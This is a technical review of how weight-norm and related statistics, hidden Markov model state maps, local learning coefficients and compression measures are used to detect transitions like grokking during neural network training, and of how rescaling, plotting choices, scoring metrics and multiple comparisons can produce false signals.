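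The regression behind this definition is close to circular. If every run has 1,000 checkpoints and one network enters the low-loss state at checkpoint 400, it has spent 40 per cent of its checkpoints in earlier states and has also converged about 40 per cent of the way through. These two figures measure almost the same thing, so R² should be high whenever a state boundary falls near the moment of convergence.

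The coefficients for modular addition fit this explanation. If convergence time were the share of training spent before the low-loss state, the coefficients would be 1 for the states before it and 0 for the rest. The actual coefficients are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95 for states 1, 2 and 5, which come before the low-loss state, and −0.20 for the low-loss state. The other two states, which are not on any of the featured routes to it, have coefficients of −0.15 and 0.18. A checkpoint spent in state 5, which counts as a detour, delays the predicted convergence by almost the same amount as one spent in state 1, which does not. The detour label mainly identifies optional states that come before convergence.

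The sign of a coefficient is not a reliable test either. The shares of a run spent in each state always add up to 1, so more time in one state means less time in others, and only differences between coefficients have a clear meaning. In the destabilised ResNet, all five coefficients are positive, although the states cannot all slow the network down relative to one another.

The average convergence times on the two branches of the ResNet map are better evidence that the routes differ, because they do not depend on the regression. But they do not show whether the branch caused the delay. A poor set of starting weights could both slow training and give the network unusual statistics. Testing this would require pushing runs out of the detour state and checking whether they converge sooner. Hu and colleagues instead changed the network and the training settings, which alters the whole map.

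### What the states leave out

A hidden Markov model always returns discrete states, even when the change is smooth. If a norm falls steadily from 50 to 30, a model with four states will divide the fall into bands centred near 47.5, 42.5, 37.5 and 32.5. The resulting map has four stages and three transitions, although the norm fell at the same rate throughout. CIFAR-100 seems to be an example, because Hu and colleagues describe its training as smooth, and the same kind of change occurs at each of its transitions. A state boundary is therefore evidence of an abrupt change only if the original statistics also shift sharply there.

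The method explains finished runs but does not forecast. Hu and colleagues say this about the regression, which uses the shares from the whole run. Standardisation also depends on later data, because it uses the average and standard deviation of up to the first 1,000 checkpoints. At checkpoint 50 of a live run, those values would have to come from earlier runs.

Standardising within each run also discards absolute levels. A norm that falls from 60 to 40 and another that falls from 30 to 20 at the same pace give identical curves. Absolute levels can matter a great deal, since networks clamped at a higher norm took much longer to grok. Without them, a drop of 1.68 standard deviations does not correspond to a particular weight norm that an engineer could aim for.

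Leaving out the embeddings matters especially in modular addition, because the embedding matrix contains the sines and cosines of the input numbers. Part of the general solution therefore forms in weights that are missing from the statistics given to the hidden Markov model. The statistics of later layers may change as a result, but they would reflect that structure only indirectly.

The fourteen statistics are also averages over matrices or summaries of the whole network, so a large change in one layer may not show up when many others stay the same.

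### Forks in language-model training

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained to fill in missing words. Five of its runs have public intermediate checkpoints. The average weight at first rose in some runs and fell in others, splitting them into groups of two and three, but all five later reached about 0.000037. The paper's text and figure caption disagree about which group rose. The split was not visible in the training loss, which fell at nearly the same rate in all five runs.

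The finished MultiBERTs differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two paths might be related to these differences, but they did not test this. They fit the model to only about 140 observations, with 28 checkpoints per run, while a single state with fourteen statistics requires 119 parameters. The difference in average weight is visible without the model, but the map as a whole is based on little data.

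Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger set of runs in *PolyPythias*. They retrained the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters, until they had ten seeds of each. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and saved 154 checkpoints. They fitted a separate hidden Markov model for each size, using five states because that number was close to the BIC optimum in every case. They standardised the statistics across seeds, which preserves differences in level between runs.

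The maps were straight for 48 of the 50 runs. The two exceptions, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were also the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average on some task, and the only ones with spikes in their training loss. Both entered state 2 early and never made the normal move to state 3, in which the L2 norm and the variance of the weights decline slightly. They moved to state 4 instead, as the spectral norm rose by 1.4 standard deviations and the variance of the singular values by 1.7. Later, the variance of the singular values dropped sharply as accuracy fell.

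According to van der Wal and colleagues, the unstable runs left the normal route long before their accuracy fell. Leaving the route would therefore be an early warning of trouble, whereas the singular values collapsed later, at about the same time as the accuracy. But two runs are few to generalise from, and the model that defined the normal route had been fitted to data that included both failures in full.

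Van der Wal and colleagues next used the share of time each run spent in each state to explain its final accuracy. The R² was 0.75 for the smallest model, then 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03 as size increased, and 0.99 for the largest. With ten runs and five states, unrelated numbers would give an average R² of 0.44, so the middle values mean little. The 0.99 comes mostly from a single run. For the largest model, they list a value for each seed which they call a regression coefficient, but the ten values add up to zero and look like predicted accuracies in standard deviations. Seed 4 has −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57 and the others lie between 0.29 and 0.49. On that reading, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation. The regression can be used to identify a badly failed run, but the high R² does not show that it can rank the eight healthy ones.

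The same qualification applies to their test of whether maps transfer between sizes, which also relied on the large runs' final accuracies. They used models fitted to smaller networks to assign states to the 410-million-parameter runs, then fitted a new regression to those runs' accuracies. The R² was at least 0.96 with states from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter networks, but 0.18 with states from the smallest network. The result is still useful because it shows that small runs, which take little compute, can define states in which a larger run's failure stands out.

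Forecasts from part of a run became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84 per cent). By then, stopping a bad run would save little compute.

The timing of the transitions is hard to interpret. In the text, van der Wal and colleagues place the first transition around step 1,000 and two more before step 10,000. Their table puts the first at steps 2,000 to 7,000 for the four smaller sizes, the next two between 18,000 and 72,000, and the last at about 100,000. If the table is right, the first transition came after the models began to answer better than chance, which happened around step 1,000. All the runs also used the same kind of learning-rate schedule, which may partly explain why the timing is similar across seeds and sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues say that the early transitions may be too uniform to reveal a link with particular mechanisms, and that interventions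 may be necessary to find one.

### Changing the order of the data

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) came closer to an intervention by changing the order in which Pythia models saw their training data. They sorted the same text samples by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. A fourth set of runs used random order. If the order of the data changed the stages of learning, the sorted runs might visit different states.

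Elgaar and Amiri fitted one hidden Markov model with five states to the 14-million-parameter runs under all four data orders, with three seeds for each. Every order produced the same sequence of states, but the time spent in each state varied. Models that saw the data sorted by word frequency spent longer in the second phase, while models trained on the other two sorted orders spent longer in the third. They conclude that the order of the data changes how long a model stays in each phase but doesn't create new phases.

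The five-state model assigned the same sequence of states to all the runs, which hid large differences between them. The researchers also tracked the singular values of the output matrix, which produces the scores for each possible next token. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order led to a sharp late rise in the concentration of these values, and sorted data did not. (They call the measure singular entropy, but it runs in the opposite direction to spectral entropy, so a high value means that a few singular values dominate.) The loss of the small models trained in random order also began to worsen late in training.

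Because the number of states is fixed at five, the hidden Markov model has to put moderately different runs into the same state. Averaging over matrices can also dilute a change confined to the output matrix. A shared sequence of states is therefore weak evidence that the models developed in the same way. The joint map also covers only the smallest model size.

Elgaar and Amiri also measured the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient divided by the squared norm of the average gradient. It was higher under random order in models of 14 to 70 million parameters, but the gap was small and inconsistent in larger models. The cause is uncertain because sorting by a linguistic score also changes when each source appears in training. For example, sorting by word frequency puts much of the computer code near the beginning.

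### Predicting final accuracy

Forecasting has gone better where researchers trained a predictor for that purpose. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) examines how to choose which of many partly trained networks to keep training. Keeping those with the highest accuracy so far is unreliable because networks overtake one another. In a set of 192 ResNet-18 networks of different widths, the ranking at epoch 50 of 100 agreed less well with the final ranking than the ranking at epoch 10 did.

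They used nine collections of image classifiers with saved checkpoints, each containing between 147 and 2,560 networks. The weight statistics in their predictors were the mean, variance, percentiles and range of the weights at the current checkpoint and the three before it. These contain much the same information as norms, because for a known number of weights, the mean and variance determine the L2 norm and the range sets close limits on the maximum norm.

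The main predictor was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Städeli and colleagues trained it on finished runs and then applied it to other runs from the same collection. Every five epochs, the procedure ranked the remaining networks by predicted final accuracy and dropped the lowest. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best network in the original group and the best one that survived. The last column gives the share of the truly best networks that survived in the three varied collections.

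| Basis for ranking | Shortfall, six collections of convolutional networks | Shortfall, three varied collections | Best networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 0.51 | 6.43 | 11% |
| Curve fitted to past accuracy | 0.62 | 6.89 | 5% |
| Neural network given past accuracy | 0.56 | 2.47 | 10% |
| XGBoost, past accuracy and loss | 0.40 | 0.51 | 20% |
| XGBoost, weight statistics | 0.60 | 0.18 | 67% |
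| XGBoost, both | 0.54 | 0.17 | 72% |

On the convolutional networks, choosing by current accuracy already gave a nearly optimal network, and weight statistics gave no advantage over it. Current accuracy was a poor guide on the three varied collections, which contain ResNet-18s and vision transformers of different widths. About 95 per cent of the improvement there came from using XGBoost on the accuracy and loss history alone. Adding weight statistics reduced the shortfall by a further 0.34 points. The clearer benefit of adding them was that selection kept many more of the best networks.

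Part of that contribution may be unrelated to training progress. Random initial weights usually have a smaller variance in wider layers, so the predictor can use the variance to estimate a network's width, which affects final accuracy. In one collection of ResNet-18s of different widths, the predictor kept 99 per cent of the best networks. Städeli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a fair test needs a baseline that receives the width directly.

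When predicting accuracy only five epochs ahead, the best predictor with weight statistics had a typical error about a fifth lower than that of the neural network given past accuracy. The lower error did not reliably improve the choice of which networks to drop. The method also needs many finished runs on the same task, and the team tested it only on recorded runs. It predicts a level of accuracy, so the results do not show whether weight statistics can predict when a sudden improvement will happen.

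### Detecting regimes from activations

Fitting a hidden Markov model determines its states, but a simpler approach is to define states with thresholds chosen in advance. In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) feeds the same 100 sentences to a language model every 50 steps and compares its final-layer activations with those from the previous checkpoint. The model is in a stable regime if the activations are very similar, a chaotic regime if they are very different, and a transition otherwise. The method uses no weight statistics, and once the thresholds are set, it needs only the current and previous checkpoints.

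McEntire trained two models from scratch for 2,000 steps with five seeds each. The 124-million-parameter model was in the stable regime at about a third of its checkpoints and in the chaotic regime at 4 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was in the chaotic regime 64 per cent of the time and in the stable regime at no more than two checkpoints per run. The step at which training moved from the chaotic regime to the transition regime varied by at most 50 steps between seeds.

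That consistency is less informative than it appears, because all the runs followed a schedule that reduced the learning rate towards zero, and smaller steps make successive checkpoints more alike whatever the model has learned. A run at a constant learning rate would show how much of the apparent stability comes from the schedule. McEntire also did not test whether the boundaries match changes in what the models can do.

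The regimes were meant to help decide when to skip training steps by extrapolating the weights. Extending the line between the last two checkpoints by five steps reduced the loss in 24 per cent of attempts in the smaller model's stable regime, and in 37 per cent in the larger model's transition regime. Extrapolating from the optimiser's running averages produced losses more than 100 times too high, which McEntire attributes to an explosion in the norm of the predicted change. A simpler cause may be that the printed formula omits the learning rate, which would make every predicted step 20,000 times too long at the peak rate of 0.00005.

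## How to tell a real transition from an artefact, and which statistic to choose

A jump in a norm can come from learning, but also from a change of scale, a plotting choice or chance. Combining many statistics does not rule out the other causes, and tracking more statistics makes a false alarm by chance more likely.

### Different weights, same outputs

A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero between its layers. Multiplying the input to this operation by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if we multiply all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network gives the same output for every input. But if each layer's weights had an L2 norm of 5, the norms are now 50 and 0.5, and the norm of the two layers together has risen from 7.1 to 50.

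In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to question the idea that networks generalise better when they settle in flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights change. In the example, the first layer's gradient shrinks to a tenth and the second layer's grows tenfold. The curvature of the loss shrinks to a hundredth in the first layer and grows a hundredfold in the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that a network at any minimum with some curvature can be rescaled into an equivalent network whose minimum is as sharp as one likes.

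The two networks are equivalent only until training resumes. The second layer's weights are now a tenth of their former size and its gradient is ten times as large, so a step of gradient descent changes the layer 100 times as much relative to its size. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives an example of two equivalent networks that compute very different functions after a single update.

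In an ordinary run, weight decay can have an effect similar to rescaling layers by hand. Under gradient descent with small steps, the loss gradient adds the same amount to the squared norms of both layers, so it cannot change the difference between them. Weight decay shrinks that difference. Suppose the layers start with norms of 50 and 0.5, the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.001, and the gradient updates offset the decay just enough to keep the outputs fixed.

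| Step | First layer's norm | Second layer's norm | Norm of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 18.5 |
| 2,000 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 3,000 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 |

The combined norm falls by 86 per cent and then levels off, much as it does in grokking, but the network's answers never change. The product of the two layer norms stays at 25 throughout, so plotting it beside the combined norm would show that the fall comes from the two layer norms moving closer to each other.

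In a ReLU network, we can rescale every checkpoint so that its layers have equal norms, without changing the outputs, and then recompute the statistic. If the jump disappears, it came from the balance between layers. This is a better check than comparing outputs between checkpoints, which cannot rule out learning because hidden progress can leave the outputs almost unchanged.

Even scale-free measures such as the L1/L2 ratio and spectral entropy can change if we rescale a single neuron. For example, if the first layer's matrix is diag(1, 1), we can multiply one neuron's incoming weights by 7 and divide its outgoing weights by 7 without changing the function the network computes. The layer's L1/L2 ratio then falls from 1.41 to 1.13 and its spectral entropy from 1 to 0.54. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but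 not sufficient, since rescaling is only one of many ways to change weights without changing the function.

### How plots create and hide jumps

The choice of time axis, like widely spaced checkpoints, can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a norm grows at a constant rate for 100,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the last fifth of the axis covers steps 10,000 to 100,000 and contains 90 per cent of the growth, so the curve looks flat and then rises sharply. A linear axis can also mislead, because a rise spread over the first 100 steps would look like a vertical line, whereas it would fill two fifths of the logarithmic axis.

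Smoothing can make a statistic appear to give early warning. If a norm jumps at step 10,000 and the plot shows an average over the 500 steps on either side, the curve starts to rise at step 9,500. Averaging only past values avoids this but spreads the jump over later steps.

A total norm can hide a change in one layer. Twelve layers with a norm of 10 each have a combined L2 norm of 34.6. Doubling one layer's norm raises the total by 12 per cent, and halving it lowers the total by only 3 per cent. Plotting every layer separately takes no extra computation because the total already requires each layer's sum of squares.

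Averaging over seeds can make sharp jumps look like a gradual rise. If ten runs each jump at a different moment, from step 10,000 to step 19,000, their average climbs for 9,000 steps although no single run does. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) avoids this by lining up the runs at the transition before averaging. The alignment should use behaviour, such as the step at which test accuracy passes 95 per cent. If we instead align each run at the largest jump in the norm itself, even pure noise will produce a jump in the average.

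Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that both averages and single runs can mislead. They trained transformers of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one mostly successful and the other mostly unsuccessful. As size increased, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one network per size could therefore see either a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

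The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error. These experiments vary network size rather than training time, but the same problem arises when runs with different seeds learn at different times. Plotting each seed as its own line is therefore safest.

### Scores that turn gradual improvement into a jump

The behaviour that a norm is supposed to predict can also look more abrupt than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined claims that large language models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. If each token of an answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the score counts only answers in which all L tokens are right, then

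accuracy = p^L

| Chance that one token is right | Accuracy, 5-token answers | Accuracy, 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.60 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% |

Accuracy on long answers stays near zero during most of the improvement. A small test set makes this worse, because with 100 questions the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for models of the GPT-3 family, even the small models were better than chance at arithmetic. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under either exact match or a score for whether the model's top multiple-choice answer was right.

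The same arithmetic can exaggerate a norm's lead time. Suppose p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 10,000 steps, and a weight norm rises with it. Accuracy on 20-token answers passes 5 per cent only at about step 9,000. The norm would seem to give about 9,000 steps of warning, although the two rose together. Lead times should therefore be measured against a continuous measure of behaviour, such as the probability of the right answer.

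Some jumps remain even under a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score, which averages squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others, and that it is still unknown which of the others reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

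*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, as evidence of a real reorganisation. Such agreement makes it less likely that the jump is an artefact of one score. It is weaker evidence against other explanations, because a change in the learning rate or the data could move all the measures at once.

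### How often a false alarm occurs

Suppose a researcher watches fourteen statistics, as many as Hu and colleagues used, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing an abrupt change in a run where nothing important happens. If the statistics are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

The L1 norm, the L2 norm and the variance of the weights usually move together, so the true figure for those fourteen is probably lower. It would be higher if the 5 per cent applied to each checkpoint rather than to the whole run. With 100 independent checkpoints, even a single statistic would then produce at least one false alarm in 99 per cent of runs.

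Jumps can also, by chance, coincide with learning. If each of the fourteen statistics jumps three times at random moments in a run of 50,000 steps, the chance that at least one jump falls in the 1,000 steps before the network generalises is 57 per cent. A researcher who looks for a precursor after the run will therefore often find one. But if the researcher then tests that statistic on new seeds, the chance that it jumps in the same window is only 6 per cent in the next run, and about 0.3 per cent in both of the next two.

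One remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of statistics. Lowering each statistic's rate to 0.36 per cent keeps the overall rate at or below 5 per cent, even when the statistics are related. But such a low rate is hard to measure, since it means one false alarm in 280 control runs.

Comparing largest jumps needs fewer runs. This method puts all fourteen statistics on a common scale and finds the largest jump in any of them for each of 19 control runs and for the run of interest. If the run of interest is no different from the controls, it has a one in twenty chance of having the largest jump among the 20 runs. The relationships between the statistics need no separate correction, because they affect the controls in the same way.

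### A test in six steps

1. Fix the statistic and the rule for detecting a change before looking at the runs. A rule might be that the norm of one named layer falls by more than 5 per cent within 500 steps and stays down for the next three checkpoints. A pilot run can help to set these numbers, but it should not count as evidence afterwards.

2. Repeat the experiment with new seeds and report all of them, including runs where the statistic changed but the behaviour did not.

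3. Train the same network on noise or random labels with the same settings, as Barak and colleagues did for parity. A network can still memorise random labels, so a jump that appears in both runs may mark memorisation, but it can't be specific to finding the rule.

4. Mark every change in learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data on the plot, and then move one of them. A falling learning rate, for example, can raise the gradient norm late in training. Moving the schedule may also change how fast the network learns, so the question is whether the statistic and the behaviour still change together.

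5. Measure behaviour at the same checkpoints with a continuous score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends checking whether the change survives other scores, other prompts and separate subsets of the test questions.

6. Change the statistic directly and see whether the timing of the behaviour changes, as the experiments that clamped the weight norm did. The intervention needs its own control, such as rescaling the weights just as often to their usual norm.

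A statistic that passes the first five steps can be used to flag a change even if it doesn't cause that change. The sixth step matters to anyone who wants to use the statistic to speed up, delay or prevent the change.

Step 1 is harder than it sounds because a detection rule involves many choices. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided training into stages at the points where a measure of the loss landscape levelled off. They note that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as level. Once they had fixed these choices, a program could find the stages without further judgement. In a small language model, the first four stages appeared with all five seeds, but the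 last stage split into further stages with three of them.

### Sharpening with system size

None of these steps establishes a phase transition in the physicists' sense, which requires comparing systems of different sizes. Suppose networks learn modular addition with 10 per cent of seeds when they train on 30 per cent of all pairs, and with 90 per cent of seeds when they train on 38 per cent, so the change is 8 percentage points wide. If the width falls from 8 to 4, 2 and then 1 with each doubling of the modulus, the change may be a phase transition. If it falls from 8 to 5, 4.2 and then 4.0, the sharpening is levelling off and the change is a smooth crossover.

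Larger networks may take more or fewer training steps overall, so when the horizontal axis is training time, the width of the change should be expressed as a fraction of the time at which it occurs, not as a number of steps.

Žunkovič and Ilievski analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. Positive examples are numbers above 1 that become exponentially rarer further out, and negative examples are their mirror image below −1. The classifier has a single adjustable number, a cut-off, and labels everything above it positive. Training moves the cut-off towards the average of the training inputs. In one of their examples, it starts at 21 and that average is 0.7, so

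cut-off at time t = 0.7 + 20.3 × e^(−t)

Any positive example between 1 and the cut-off gets the wrong label. The test error on an unlimited supply of new examples is therefore

test error = ½ × (1 − e^(1 − cut-off)), or zero once the cut-off is below 1

| Time | Cut-off | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.45 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.07 | 3.5% |
| 4.21 | 1.00 | 0 |

The cut-off moves smoothly throughout, but the error curve has a corner where it reaches zero. Just before that point, the error is proportional to the time remaining, and afterwards it is exactly zero. Physicists call a change with a corner but no jump a second-order transition. Its critical exponent is the power to which the remaining time is raised, which is 1 here.

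The size that goes to infinity in this model is the number of test examples. With a finite test set, the measured error falls in small steps and reaches zero slightly too soon, when the model classifies the last test example correctly. On average, this happens about 0.06 time units early with 100 test examples, half of them positive, and about 0.0007 early with 10,000.

Žunkovič and Ilievski treat training time as the quantity that drives the transition, as temperature does in physics. Bi and colleagues instead vary the share of examples placed in the training set. A positive result in one of these tests does not imply a positive result in the other, because adding test examples helps locate the corner more precisely but does not make the network larger.

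A strict phase transition can also look gradual. When the examples have D dimensions and fill two separate balls, the critical exponent is (D + 1)/2. In ten dimensions, the error shrinks as the remaining time to the power 5.5, so halving the remaining time cuts the error by a factor of about 45. The curve approaches zero so gently that an ordinary plot would show no corner.

The model assumes that the network has already learned features that separate the two classes, so it omits the part of grokking that norms are supposed to detect. With typical training sets, the model also shows little delay between fitting the training data and reaching zero test error. A long delay required unusual training sets whose examples lay far from the boundary.

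### What costlier measures add

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes how many ways there are to change a network's weights slightly without raising its loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function. Consider all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest value. As the margin shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

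volume ∝ margin^LLC

If the loss rises with the square of a weight, cutting the margin to a hundredth cuts that weight's permitted range to a tenth, so the weight contributes 1/2 to the LLC. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the range shrinks only to about a third, and the contribution is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is therefore 3/4 for a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ that does not depend on w₃.

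The LLC does not depend on steepness. A loss of 100w² has the same LLC as a loss of w², because a constant factor changes the volume but not the power. In theory, layer rescaling therefore leaves the LLC unchanged, which is an advantage over norms and curvature.

The exact LLC is impractical to compute for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated it. From each checkpoint, they took 200 small, noisy training steps with a pull back towards the starting weights, measured the average rise in loss, and repeated this 20 times. A small rise means the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much, so the LLC is low. For a language model with about 3 million parameters, the estimates took around 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, although a version with fewer repetitions took about 2 hours per run on another type of chip.

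The estimates also assume that the network is at a minimum of the loss, where the LLC is defined, but a half-trained network usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values anyway, but they describe the reason as an open problem. The step size and the strength of the pull also need tuning.

In their language model, the boundaries between stages matched recognisable changes. By step 900, the model had learned which token tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. Induction heads and the heads that support them formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The LLC fell from step 6,500 to 8,500, which suggests that the model was becoming simpler in some respect even as it gained an ability.

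A second transformer learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In its later stages, from step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell while the L2 norm of the weights rose. Over the same period, many weights in its last normalisation layer dropped to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Judged by the L2 norm alone, the network would have seemed to be growing more complex. Measures of curvature take more computation than a norm, and they revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

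In grokking, the L2 norm can work as well as the LLC, and it takes less compute. An informal experiment on modular addition found that the LLC closely followed the test loss, even though it was estimated from training data alone. In a repeat with slightly different settings, the L2 norm gave nearly the same curve as the LLC, probably because the general rule for modular addition is simpler than memorisation and also has a smaller norm. The two statistics need not agree in general, and they did not in the transformer that learned linear rules.

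In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measure a network's complexity by the size of its compressed file. They coarsen the network by rounding its weights and reducing the rank of its matrices, searching for the coarsest version that changes the training loss by less than a set limit. They then compress that version with gzip. A network that follows a simple rule should compress to a smaller file than one that stores many separate answers.

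Coarsening matters because trained weights still contain random digits from initialisation and from the order of the data. DeMoss and colleagues report that without it, the compressed size would stay roughly flat throughout training, at more than ten times the coarsened size. They also explain that a norm is a poor substitute for complexity, because a network whose weights are all 10 has a larger norm than one whose weights are all 1 but is no more complex.

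Weight decay may not remove the detail either. In a simplified calculation, a positive weight with a maximum size of 1 and a precision of 0.001 can store log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. Halving the maximum removes one bit, while coarsening the precision from 0.001 to 0.1 removes more than six. A network can therefore have small weights and still store a lot of information in their later digits.

On their grokking tasks, complexity rose as the networks memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. It stayed high in networks trained without regularisation, which never generalised. The pattern held for several limits on how much compression could change the loss. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that several measures of complexity fall similarly at the time of grokking. The fall therefore signals generalisation as it happens rather than before it. The L2 norm also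 rises and falls in many grokking runs, so compression adds the most information where the norm doesn't track the test loss.

An engineer can calculate norms at every checkpoint and use the LLC or compression, which need more compute, only on a few checkpoints before and after a suspicious change. If a norm jumps but neither the LLC nor the compression measure changes, rescaling becomes a more likely explanation.

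### Matching the statistic to the expected change

The choice of statistic depends on how the expected change would alter the weights. If that is unknown, logging all four kinds of statistic below adds little overhead and is reasonable as long as the false-alarm rate is calculated across all four.

| Expected change | Statistic | Main confounder | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weights or neurons grow | Maximum norm of weight movement, plotted with the next ten largest changes | The maximum of many random changes also grows, and is higher in larger layers | The same network trained on random labels |
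| A matrix gains one strong direction | Spectral norm of weight movement, and the gap between the two largest singular values | A strong pattern in the inputs that has nothing to do with the task | The same inputs with random labels |
| The overall scale of the weights changes | L2 norm of each layer | Weight decay, normalisation layers and rescaling between layers | The same statistic after giving all layers equal norms, where the network allows it, and a run with different weight decay |
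| Training becomes unstable | Gradient norm, and the largest weight change in a single step | A falling learning rate or an unusual batch | A run at a constant learning rate, with gradients recomputed on a fixed large batch |
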